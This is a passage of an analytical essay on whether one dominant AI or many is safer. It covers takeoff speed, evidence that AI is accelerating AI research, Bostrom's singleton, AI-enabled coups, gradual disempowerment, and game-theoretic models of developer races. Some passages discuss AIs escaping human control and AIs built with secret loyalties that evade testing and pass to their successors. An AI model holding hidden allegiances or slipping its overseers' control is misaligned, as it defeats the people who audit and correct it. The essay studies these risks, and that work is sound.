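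Critics of the comparison mostly object that it produces bad policy. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat*, a 2024 commentary from Stanford's centre for international security, warns that equating AI with a sudden nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race dangerous. AI Frontiers describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something outsiders cannot get elsewhere. It favours modelling AI rules on the bodies that set standards for aviation, medicines and telecommunications.

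Amodei has compared selling Nvidia's chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Siegler objects that this comparison treats the chips as the weapon, when the weapon was supposed to be AI. The comparison would be more accurate if the chips stood for enriched uranium, an ingredient that a government can still try to withhold. Khawam (2026) takes this approach in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, arguing that export controls can still reduce these risks, but only if governments apply them at the right points in the supply chain.

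The vocabulary of nuclear policy has spread to discussions of open models. Lopez Conte (2026), in *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, written for the UN's disarmament research institute, discusses their "proliferation" among malicious non-state groups and finds that policy has not kept pace. The nuclear precedent offers little guidance on such groups. As far as anyone knows, none has ever had a nuclear weapon, so neither Waltz's deterrence nor the IAEA's inspections have been tested against a nuclear-armed group.

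## One dominant AI or many

Nuclear weapons spread to nine governments over about sixty years, so every arsenal after the first appeared in a world that already had at least one. OpenAI's founders expected AI to spread faster and much further, but their argument also depended on it spreading as fast as it improved. If one AI pulls far ahead, people with older models can't do much to restrain it. Even if many comparable AIs exist, people may be no better off than under a single authority that works well. Altman told Levy that many AIs were more likely than one and that he preferred them, but gave little support for either view.

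### How much a head start is worth

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that whether the leading developer gains a decisive strategic advantage depends on the size of its lead and the length of the takeoff, the period between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence. If the takeoff lasts days, two independent projects will hardly ever go through it at the same time, so the first to start will be alone. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it together. Bostrom thought a takeoff of months or years could turn out either way.

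Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival. In a ten-year takeoff, the rival is 95% of the way through when the leader finishes. In a three-month takeoff, the leader finishes three months before the rival starts.

As a rough illustration, suppose that a takeoff multiplies an AI's capability by 1,000 (an invented figure) at a steady exponential rate, and that the rival follows the same path after a delay. If the lead is *L* and the takeoff lasts *T*, the leader is at most 1,000^(*L*/*T*) times as capable as the rival, or 1,000 times if *L* is longer than *T*.

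| Length of takeoff | Leader's greatest advantage with a six-month lead | Leader's greatest advantage with a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| Three years | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| One year | 32 times | 5.6 times |
| Three months | 1,000 times | 1,000 times |

A developer whose AI is 1.4 times as capable as the next one has a better product, and a rival with more chips could make up the difference. At the end of 2026, the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. On these numbers, a three-month lead becomes dangerous only if the takeoff lasts about a year or less.

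A lead can also shrink if rivals hire the leader's staff, read its papers or steal its files, and grow if the leader keeps its progress secret and uses its AI to work faster. Past races give an idea of how long leads usually are. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb 49 months after the United States did, while the United States launched a satellite less than four months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik.

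A developer with a large enough lead might still not use it, as the United States mostly did not use its nuclear monopoly. Bostrom thought human organisations hold back for reasons an AI might not share. People rarely risk everything they have for a chance to double it, they follow rules against aggression, they are unsure whether they would win, and a leader planning a conquest has to worry about betrayal. An AI that single-mindedly pursued a goal might have none of these inhibitions, so the American example is a better guide to AIs under human control than to AIs that have escaped it.

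### Arguments for and against a sudden jump

Bostrom expressed the speed of a takeoff, the rate at which an AI's intelligence grows, as optimisation power (the skilled work that people and machines put into improving the AI) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the next improvement is). An AI that can do AI research adds to the optimisation power, but recalcitrance rises as researchers use up the easy ideas. People who disagree about takeoff speed mostly disagree about which effect is stronger.

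Alexander argued on Slate Star Codex that improving AI gets easier once it has passed a fairly low level. Evolution took twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to reach people with nuclear weapons. On an imaginary scale of how much evolutionary work a brain required, he put cows at 90, chimpanzees at 99, *Homo erectus* at 99.9 and modern humans at 100. Nearly all the practical differences would then fall within a tiny part of the scale, which an AI might cross very quickly.

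He also thought that human brains are limited mostly by biological accidents, such as the need for a baby's head to fit through the birth canal. Computers have no such limits. Once researchers understood the basic principles, perhaps well enough to build an AI as intelligent as a cow, they might reach human intelligence by simulating more neurons, and superintelligence by multiplying that number by ten.

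Alexander was partly right, because much of the progress since 2015 has come from making similar systems larger. But each tenfold increase in size costs money, and a company cannot build the data centres or raise the billions that Anthropic now spends each quarter overnight. Rivals can also see the company expanding and do the same.

His evolutionary evidence is ambiguous too. Human brains have changed little in the last few tens of thousands of years, so most of the progress from spears to nuclear weapons came from people accumulating knowledge and passing it on. In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also objected that evolution did not select chimpanzees for inventing technology, so their failure to do it is weak evidence of how hard it is. AI developers do select for useful abilities, so they should get a fairly useful AI before they get an extremely useful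 one. In Christiano's "slow" takeoff, world output would double within four years before it ever doubled within one, which is still very fast by ordinary standards.

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, had debated the matter at length on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. Yudkowsky thought a single small project might build an AI that could rewrite its own code, with each improvement making it better at finding the next. He compared this with the first nuclear reactor, where Enrico Fermi's team withdrew a control rod slightly further and the reaction began to grow by itself. He thought the AI could then outgrow the rest of the world, because its improvements would stay inside the project that made them.

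Hanson doubted that one project could outgrow everyone else combined. He thought that a capable mind needs a vast amount of knowledge, and that most innovation consists of small improvements by many firms, which sell them to each other or copy them. He did think machine intelligence might cut the time world output takes to double to weeks, from about fifteen years in the industrial era and about a thousand years in the farming era. But he expected the whole economy to speed up together, much as industry spread from Britain to its neighbours.

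Hanson's view would support OpenAI's founders even if they were wrong to assume gradual progress. Alexander held that a hard takeoff would make their plan useless, but in Hanson's scenario many powers survive extremely rapid growth because they trade and copy just as rapidly. If the leaders keep their improvements to themselves, however, rapid growth turns a small lead into a large one.

Yudkowsky and Hanson could each point to some support in the following years. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go without studying human games, and after three days it beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a simple design can advance very quickly without much accumulated knowledge. Hanson answered that one board game was weak evidence about general intelligence. The language models that followed fit Hanson's view better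 in one respect, since they learn from a huge amount of human writing and several companies build them by similar methods. But Hanson had a broad economy in mind, and far fewer companies than that can afford to compete in building the most advanced models.

### How much AI is speeding up AI research

AI now does part of the work of improving AI, so researchers can try to measure the feedback that Yudkowsky described. METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face incident, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reading internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

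METR's estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other laboratories' models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of it. However, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself.

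Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers go faster. The company apparently regards its knowledge of how AI speeds up its research as a competitive advantage, but OpenAI's founders wanted labs to share that kind of knowledge.

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment.) The calculation has three steps:

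1. An AI's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by how efficiently its software uses that compute. Since growth in training compute did not speed up, the software has to improve about two to three times as fast as before.
2. Software research needs people and also computers for experiments. If both matter equally, progress is proportional to √(labour × experimental compute). Making it two to three times as fast with the same computers therefore takes four to nine times as much labour.
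3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. This brings the estimate to about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report about a twelvefold speed-up. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Other evidence suggests a smaller effect on researchers. Anthropic stated that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Starting from that figure, Kwa (2026) concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagreed with even that conclusion.

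Tadepalli (2026) objects in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong reason to buy them more computers for experiments, so some of the acceleration comes from the extra computers. In Tadepalli's formula, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling labour alone raises progress by 46%, while doubling both doubles it. Allowing for the extra computers brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

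Who is right matters less to the distribution argument than one might expect, because the leading laboratories have both the best internal models and the most chips. They would have the advantage whether AI labour or experiments caused most of the acceleration. If Tadepalli's explanation is right, though, governments have more scope to intervene, because they can limit the use of computers for research more easily than they can limit ideas.

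The public may also see the acceleration late. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the data on released models alone fit a single jump and otherwise steady progress, but that Anthropic's unreleased models make a lasting acceleration hard to deny. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its own successors.) So one company could extend its lead internally while the models on sale still looked closely matched.

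Google DeepMind gave a different account in October 2026, saying it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend, but the laboratory credited this to more compute and investment. On 29 November, however, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless much changed within weeks or Kavukcuoglu counted any useful help from AI as self-improvement.

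If only Anthropic has accelerated, its rivals could soon be unable to catch up. A company that starts three months ahead of a rival, and makes two years' worth of ordinary progress in a year while the rival makes one, finishes the year fifteen months ahead. If its competitors have accelerated too, the companies' relative positions need not change much. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration across the industry on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering and are made by several companies. The evidence so far therefore suggests that a few laboratories are moving faster at roughly the same time, which is far from both one dominant AI and Altman's "many, many AIs".

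Forecasts of AI progress vary widely. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In a debate published by Dwarkesh Patel that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produced AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. These forecasts are about timing, which doesn't settle whether one AI will dominate, because progress could be sudden even if it comes late, and several companies could stay at a similar level even if it comes early.

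One owner might gain a great deal from having many AIs, even if the AIs became no more intelligent. In June 2026 Google DeepMind published *From AGI to ASI*, a paper whose authors include the company's co-founder Shane Legg. 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), a Chinese summary of the paper, gives the example of a thousand AIs of human ability whose number grows tenfold every year, reaching a hundred million after five years. The paper treats such a population as a superintelligence, even if no single AI in it is more intelligent than a person. If all these AIs worked for one company, their number would not provide the safety that Altman expected from having many AIs.

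### A single authority need not be a tyrant

Altman contrasted many AIs with a single overwhelming one, which makes the choice look easy. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes a wider range of possibilities. A singleton is a single highest authority that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and effectively control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. It could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that guaranteed everyone's security and otherwise left people alone.

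A singleton does not need a government. Bostrom imagined a moral code whose followers give preference to one another. Once enough people follow it and can check that others do, joining is in everyone else's interest, and the code could eventually coordinate the whole world. People within a singleton can pursue as many different aims as they do in a liberal democracy.

All singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems. Bostrom thought one would probably form eventually, because human societies have grown from bands and chiefdoms into nation states and international institutions. He expected better surveillance to make a singleton easier to establish, and wider use of cryptography to make some kinds harder to establish. The cypherpunks may therefore have been working against centralised rule of any kind, including democratic rule.

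In his later paper on openness, Bostrom pointed out that publishing AI research probably makes it less likely that a small group will capture the future, and also makes any singleton less likely. OpenAI's founders treated these as the same benefit. But someone could be glad to prevent rule by a few and still regret losing the chance of a democratic world authority.

### What many independent powers may fail to prevent

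Bostrom's case against a multipolar outcome is that several actors can together produce a result that none of them wants. In an arms race, for example, each state buys weapons because the others do, and all of them pay for it even if no war follows. A singleton could forbid the race and police cheap weapons such as the engineered microorganism Bostrom described. Bostrom added that agreement might be easier to reach if fewer actors had advanced AI at the start, which is a direct argument against giving it to as many people as possible.

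His other main example is digital workers, AIs that can do a person's job and that their owners can copy. Suppose a worker earns its owner $20 an hour and costs $1 an hour in hardware and electricity. Each owner gains $19 an hour by making another copy, so they all keep copying until there are so many workers that one more earns only $1 an hour. By then the workers have to work as hard as they can just to pay for the machines they run on, and a human who competes for the same job also earns $1 an hour.

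If digital workers have experiences, as Bostrom thought they might, competition could produce an immense number of miserable lives. A country could pass laws to protect them, but software moves abroad more easily than people or factories, and investors would prefer places with weaker laws. Bostrom did not claim to know where the process would end, but he worried that a fragmented world could not steer it. He saw no reason to expect that the programs best at surviving such competition would also be the happiest or most valuable.

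This argument is strongest if many parties in many countries can run digital workers, as the founders hoped. It is weaker if only a few parties still control the necessary chips, because a treaty among a few governments might then be enough to limit copying without a singleton. Governments cooperated in a similar way under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out most of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and relatively few companies made those chemicals. A singleton also would not necessarily prevent the outcome Bostrom feared, since a world government that wanted cheap labour could copy workers to the same point.

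### Mistakes, exits and permanent rulers

Bostrom also set out much of the case for plurality in the 2005 paper. When one state adopts a ruinous economic policy, others may overtake it, some of its people may leave, and inventions from abroad still reach those who stay. Reformers can point to a neighbour that does better, and other states may even intervene. None of this can happen under a bad singleton, because there is nothing outside it. Bostrom suggested that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it. That variety would help it correct honest mistakes, but a bad singleton would have no reason to allow it.

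This matters for freedom as well as for good policy. A dissident can criticise a government from another country, and a worker with several possible employers can refuse an order. A sole authority may grant the same freedoms, but people keep them only as long as it allows. Hughes made a similar point when he told cypherpunks not to expect large organisations to give them privacy as a gift.

The worst case is a tyranny that never ends, which the economist Bryan Caplan considered in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). He observed that totalitarian regimes have often softened under new leaders, and that contact with richer and freer countries made their people, including some of their rulers, lose faith in the system. Under a totalitarian world government, there would be no such countries. Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance of such a government arising within the next thousand years and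 lasting at least a thousand more.

A ruler's death often gives rivals an opening. AI could remove this remaining weakness, because an AI that enforces the ruler's wishes doesn't grow old. Bostrom likewise thought that surveillance and other security technologies might make a singleton stable forever.

This permanence gives the founders a good reason to prefer many powers when in doubt. Independent powers can still agree to form a world authority later, but a singleton that turns out badly may never allow the world to divide again. However, extinction is permanent too, and a multipolar world is less able to prevent wars, accidents and attacks. It keeps its options open only if it survives them, so the argument depends partly on how well defenders can protect themselves.

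### Seizing power with AI, or losing it slowly

Two papers from 2025 describe how people might lose control of their societies even if AIs do what their owners ask. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, studied how a small group could take over a state once AI can replace the human accomplices it needs today. The paper identifies three dangers:

- **Loyalty to one leader.** A head of state or of a company could make a whole workforce of AIs loyal to themselves personally, and not to the law or the institution.
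- **Secret loyalties.** Someone who builds AIs could give them a hidden allegiance that ordinary testing does not find. If these AIs then help to build their successors, they could pass it on.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could have sole use of the AIs best at hacking, designing weapons or planning, while everybody who might stop them has something much weaker.

Exclusive access is very close to Musk's "AI superpower", and part of the remedy in *AI-Enabled Coups* resembles his. The paper recommends that several independent parties have access to powerful capabilities, so that they can check one another. But these parties are mostly institutions, such as different branches of government. The paper also recommends rules that make AIs refuse to help with a coup, and audits for hidden loyalties. A downloaded model offers little of this protection, because its user can train the refusals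 away.

Sharing AI among many countries does not solve the problem either, because every country could still have a dictator with an army of loyal machines. A balance of power would keep any one dictator from ruling the world, but it would not protect their subjects, who could no longer hope that soldiers would refuse to shoot. To prevent that, AI has to be divided within each country as well as between countries.

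Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, described how humanity could lose control without a coup or conspiracy. They argued that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. If AI does these jobs better and more cheaply, institutions that rely on it will outcompete those that rely on people, and will have less reason to do what people want.

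A government that gets most of its money from oil can ignore its citizens more easily than one that has to tax their wages, and AI could put other governments in a similar position. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes similar changes happening in several areas at once and reinforcing each other. For example, companies that no longer need workers may use their wealth to influence laws, and governments that no longer need taxpayers have less reason to resist. Each step may look sensible to whoever takes it, because a firm that keeps its human staff loses business and a state that keeps human officers has a slower army.

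It is uncertain whether this process would end in people losing all influence. People who own shares or land would still have an income, and voters, while they still have the power, could tax AI companies. Elections have also survived large changes in who does the work. But this would be the first time that most institutions could function without most people.

OpenAI's founders did not consider this danger, and their plan does little to prevent it. Musk wanted AI to be an extension of each person's will, but a person with an obedient AI can still be unable to earn a living if companies have millions of equally good AIs. More competitors would probably make matters worse, because firms and states that keep people in their jobs would fall behind those that replace them with AI.

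The two papers therefore support different policies. Having several independent holders of advanced AI helps prevent a coup, because nobody can act alone. But to prevent gradual disempowerment, those holders would have to agree to give up some of the advantages of replacing people, and somebody would have to enforce the agreement. An authority strong enough to enforce it everywhere would be an obvious target for a coup.

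## How openness affects a race between developers

Many AIs can restrain one another only once they exist, and a race to build the first could make every developer less careful. In his post on Slate Star Codex, Alexander suggested thinking about two other researchers instead of Dr. Evil. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could get out of control and destroy humanity, so he tests his AI until he is confident in it. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about that and wants to finish first.

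Dr. Amoral would win a fair race, because building an AI is quicker without years of testing. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would see what was at stake and join Dr. Good, giving that team an advantage. Publication removes this advantage. If Dr. Good's team discovers the principles of AI and puts them on the internet while it is still testing, Dr. Amoral can download them, run them on his own supercomputer and skip the tests, so the least careful developer sets the pace for everyone.

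Altman's answer about the good majority doesn't apply to Dr. Amoral, who isn't trying to hurt anyone. In Bostrom's terms, publishing eases the political problem, since no one person has AI alone, but worsens the control problem, since nobody has time to solve it. Alexander thought this was a bad trade-off, but he offered the founders one excuse. From talking to people in the field, he had the impression that several Dr. Amorals were already rushing ahead, so OpenAI might be a desperate attempt by a Dr. Good to get in front with help from universities and open-source programmers.

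*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even people who try to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe. If many teams have the same design, the team most optimistic about its safety will switch it on first, and that team's optimism may be the result of a mistake.

### The lost option of pausing

In "Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development", Nick Bostrom argued that if every developer has the same algorithms, more of them will be close behind the leader. The leader then can't slow down without losing its lead.

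The size of a developer's lead matters most if some of the control work can only be done after the rest of the AI works. Bostrom supposes that a control method depends on the details of the particular AI, and that designing, installing and testing it takes six months. A developer two years ahead of its rivals can spend the six months and still be first, but one that is only two months ahead would lose its lead by doing so, perhaps to a less careful team, and may also lose influence over later events. If there are enough rivals, at least one will probably go ahead without adequate safeguards. Having more rivals also makes it harder for all of them to agree to wait.

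Open-weight models are only about three months behind the leading models, so if a leading company stopped development for six months, an open-weight model might catch up halfway through. The company would have longer if it had stronger unreleased models, and its followers might slow down once they had nobody to copy.

A close race also rules out safety measures that reduce an AI's performance. Suppose a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a long lead can accept the slower speed for a while and look for a better method. It might also use the time to arrange a worldwide agreement against launching the unsafe kind. In a close race, the slow AI loses to a fast one. Bostrom's example of a developer with a long enough lead is a large coalition well ahead in technology or computing power. OpenAI's founders wanted to avoid that sort of concentration.

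Openness may also bring advanced AI sooner, which leaves less time to prepare. Bostrom expected safety research to be fairly open in any case, so further openness would speed it up less than other AI research. He considered this a weak effect, because one laboratory's publications change the overall pace only modestly. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that AI can itself help with safety research, but if each generation of AI replaces the last twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to use each one. Much safety research also consists of evaluating risks, and finding a danger is of little use to a company that can't risk stopping.

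An early critique, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, applied this reasoning to the founding of OpenAI. It argued that DeepMind had a comfortable lead and could have taken its time to check anything dangerous, but OpenAI gave it a close competitor. The resulting race made DeepMind more dangerous than it was alone, because each team trusts itself more than the other and hurries when the other appears to. OpenAI's publications also helped other competitors, some of which might care less about safety than either laboratory.

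The first part of this criticism would apply even if OpenAI had published nothing, because it is directed at the counterweight Musk wanted as much as at giving the technology away. The founders could answer that a careful DeepMind might still have become a dictatorship, but then they would have to say how much extra accident risk they would accept to prevent that dictatorship.

### A model of teams that give up caution for speed

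Two years before OpenAI's launch, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, had described such a race in a small mathematical model. It works as follows:

- **Capability.** Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum *µ*, with every value equally likely.
- **Caution.** Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
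- **Winning.** Caution slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds the first AI.
- **Outcome.** The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.
- **Enmity.** A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards rivals. If *e* is 0, it doesn't mind who wins. If *e* is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

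The larger *µ* is, the more the race depends on skill rather than on cutting corners, because a team gains only one point by abandoning every precaution. Armstrong and colleagues calculated the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.7 and 0.4, each knows both figures, and enmity is 1. For the weaker team, a disaster is no worse than coming second, so it is willing to drop all precautions, which gives it a score of 0.4. To stay ahead, the stronger team can set its safety level no higher than 0.3. It wins at that level, and the chance of disaster is 70%.

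With enmity of 0.5, the stronger team can raise its safety to 0.6. To overtake it, the weaker team would have to set its own safety below 0.3, so trying to win would be worth less than 0.3 to it. Letting the stronger team win is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the weaker team doesn't try. The chance of disaster falls to 40%. In general, when every team knows every team's capability, the winner's safety level is the capability gap between the top two teams divided by their enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

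When enmity is 1 and *µ* is at most 1, the risk of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have, is 1 − *µ*/*n* if no team knows any capability, even its own. It is 1 − *µ*/(*n* + 1) if teams know their own capabilities or everyone's. The table shows the results for *µ* = 1, including those for lower enmity, which need longer formulas.

| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
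|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities at all | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In the model, less enmity always means less risk. Adding teams increases the risk if teams know nobody's capabilities, including their own, or if they know everyone's. If each team knows only its own capability, adding teams increases the risk when *µ* is low but can reduce it when *µ* is high. With enmity of 0.5 and *µ* = 5, for example, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

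Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that complete ignorance is always the safest condition. The most dangerous condition is either teams knowing only their own capability or teams knowing everyone's, depending on enmity and *µ*. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to complete ignorance, because teams knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Public tests now show fairly well how the leading companies' released models compare, but not what each company has yet to release.

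### What publication does in such a race

The model doesn't include publication, but it is easy to add. Suppose the stronger team in the example publishes its work, and this raises the weaker team's capability from 0.4 to 0.6. The gap between them shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1, and with enmity of 1 the chance of disaster rises from 70% to 90%. Publication may also let more teams enter the race.

However, Armstrong and colleagues include "sharing technologies or discoveries" among the ways to build trust and so reduce enmity. Because the winner's safety level is the gap divided by enmity, sharing makes the winner safer if it cuts enmity by a larger factor than it cuts the gap. In the example, the gap shrinks to a third, so enmity would have to fall to less than a third of its original level. Nobody has measured enmity between AI companies. Musk thought it would be very bad if DeepMind won, which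 suggests that his enmity was high. Nothing in his emails suggests that either laboratory's publications reduced it.

Several simplifications may make the model too pessimistic. For example, it treats safety only as a disadvantage in the race, but a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *ai arms race* argued that teams may need some kinds of safety for their AI to be effective at all. Customers don't want an AI that ignores instructions, so companies have a reason to prevent everyday failures. They have less reason to prevent a rare catastrophe that no customer has seen yet.

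In the model, the highest score also wins everything, however small the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, varied this assumption and found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead gives a large advantage. They also found that states compete less when they learn they are far apart in the race, but have more reason to cut corners when they learn they are close.

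Helping a laggard catch up can raise or lower the risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of competing states, finds that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard avoids a risky technology unless it catches up. This supports Bostrom's worry. Between highly hostile rivals, however, catching up can reduce the risk they share, because a laggard that stays behind may be desperate enough to gamble on a technology that nobody has made safe.

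A laboratory experiment gives some support to the idea that being behind encourages risk-taking. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 participants race in pairs. In each round, players chose "Safe" or "Unsafe". "Safe" moved them one step forward. "Unsafe" moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised their own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

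Players were more likely to choose Unsafe when they were behind and when their opponent had just chosen it. But Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns only in exploratory analyses, after the data did not support their preregistered hypotheses. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, and neither did players' general attitudes to risk. Setbacks affected only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster would affect everyone.

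If the pattern holds for AI companies, openness gives developers who are behind less reason to take risks, but it also makes it harder for the leader to be careful. Bostrom's argument is about the leader, and it is the stronger argument if only the leader is close to building something truly dangerous. If several developers are close, one that takes desperate risks to catch up is at least as worrying as a leader with less room for caution.

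### Sharing as a way to slow a race

Economists have recently found a case in which openness removes the race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI laboratories during the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both figures are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Only the comparison comes from the model. Under a common rule that maximised their joint profits, the laboratories would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

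Gan's laboratories race because each hopes to win a commercial prize by arriving early and bears only a third of the danger its speed adds. Both incentives grow stronger with more competitors. Two laboratories take nearly 28 months, with a 53% risk, while four or five take under 15 months, with an 81% risk.

If every laboratory instead publishes its discoveries about capabilities immediately, none can get ahead, so there is no reward for speed. A laboratory that advances the technology also advances it for all the others, so it has to take the full danger into account. In the model, the laboratories slow down to the pace set by the common rule.

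Gan lists three ways real openness falls short of this ideal. Laboratories publish late, which gives them a head start; they keep some research private; and foreign rivals can read what they publish. A more basic limit is that Gan's model fixes every laboratory's safety effort and has them all finish at the same time. It therefore can't include a Dr. Amoral who takes the shared design and finishes first by skipping the tests, which is what Alexander and Bostrom feared.

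OpenAI proposed publishing its own research, which is different from all laboratories publishing theirs. Bostrom noted that a general rule of openness might slow research by making discoveries less profitable, whereas one developer's voluntary openness would probably speed it up. If only OpenAI publishes, its rivals can use its discoveries without sharing their own.

A leading laboratory might do better to offer its discoveries in exchange for a rival's restraint than to publish them unconditionally, because once they are public it can no longer trade them. In *The IAEA Solution*, a model named after the nuclear inspection agency, the leader shares technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology. The agreement can be self-enforcing, but if the rewards of winning are high, it prevents a race only when the gap between the rivals is neither too large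 nor too small.

Developers can also share the profits while keeping the technology to themselves. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added a profit-sharing pledge to the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Every firm promises to give a share *τ* of any enormous profits to good causes. This makes losing less bad, because a firm gets some satisfaction from the winner's donations. If *d* measures how much firms dislike those causes, on the same scale as enmity, the pledge multiplies enmity by (1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τd*).

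In the example with capabilities of 0.7 and 0.4 and enmity of 1, suppose the firms pledge half their profits and *d* is 0.4. Effective enmity falls to 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. The winner's safety level rises from 0.3 to 0.48, so the chance of disaster falls from 70% to 52%, even though neither firm has published anything. Bova and colleagues found that firms are more often willing to join when the race is more dangerous, and suggested that the pledge take effect only once every competitor has signed. The pledge is hard to make credible because a company that wins might become powerful enough to ignore the courts.

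Bostrom thought that developers have less reason to put speed before safety if they expect to share fully in the benefits even when they lose the race, and that openness might serve as a commitment to share. He also suggested that developers own stock in one another or run joint research projects. OpenAI's founders could use his argument, because they promised to give away the benefits of their research. But a company that can stop publishing whenever it likes has not really committed to sharing.

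### Knowing how far along a rival is

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that it is best if nobody knows anybody's capability, but Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reached almost the opposite conclusion. In their model, two firms can speed up, slow down or stop at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more capable firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

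Both firms race when the risk is low. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and both can wait for safety research to catch up without a government forcing them to. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Waiting is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that starts racing can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

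The two results differ mainly because teams in the older model choose their safety level once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other and can speed up when a rival does. Real companies adjust as they go, so the newer model is more realistic in this respect. It is an argument for openness about capabilities, but not for publishing code or trained AI models. A company could let inspectors see how capable its best internal AI model is without helping anyone build a copy.

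### What outsiders can find

Bostrom thought the best safety argument for openness was that outsiders could examine the AI. They could also use that access to improve its abilities, and if safety and abilities improved equally, openness would seem to make no difference to the race. He gave two reasons to expect safety to improve more.

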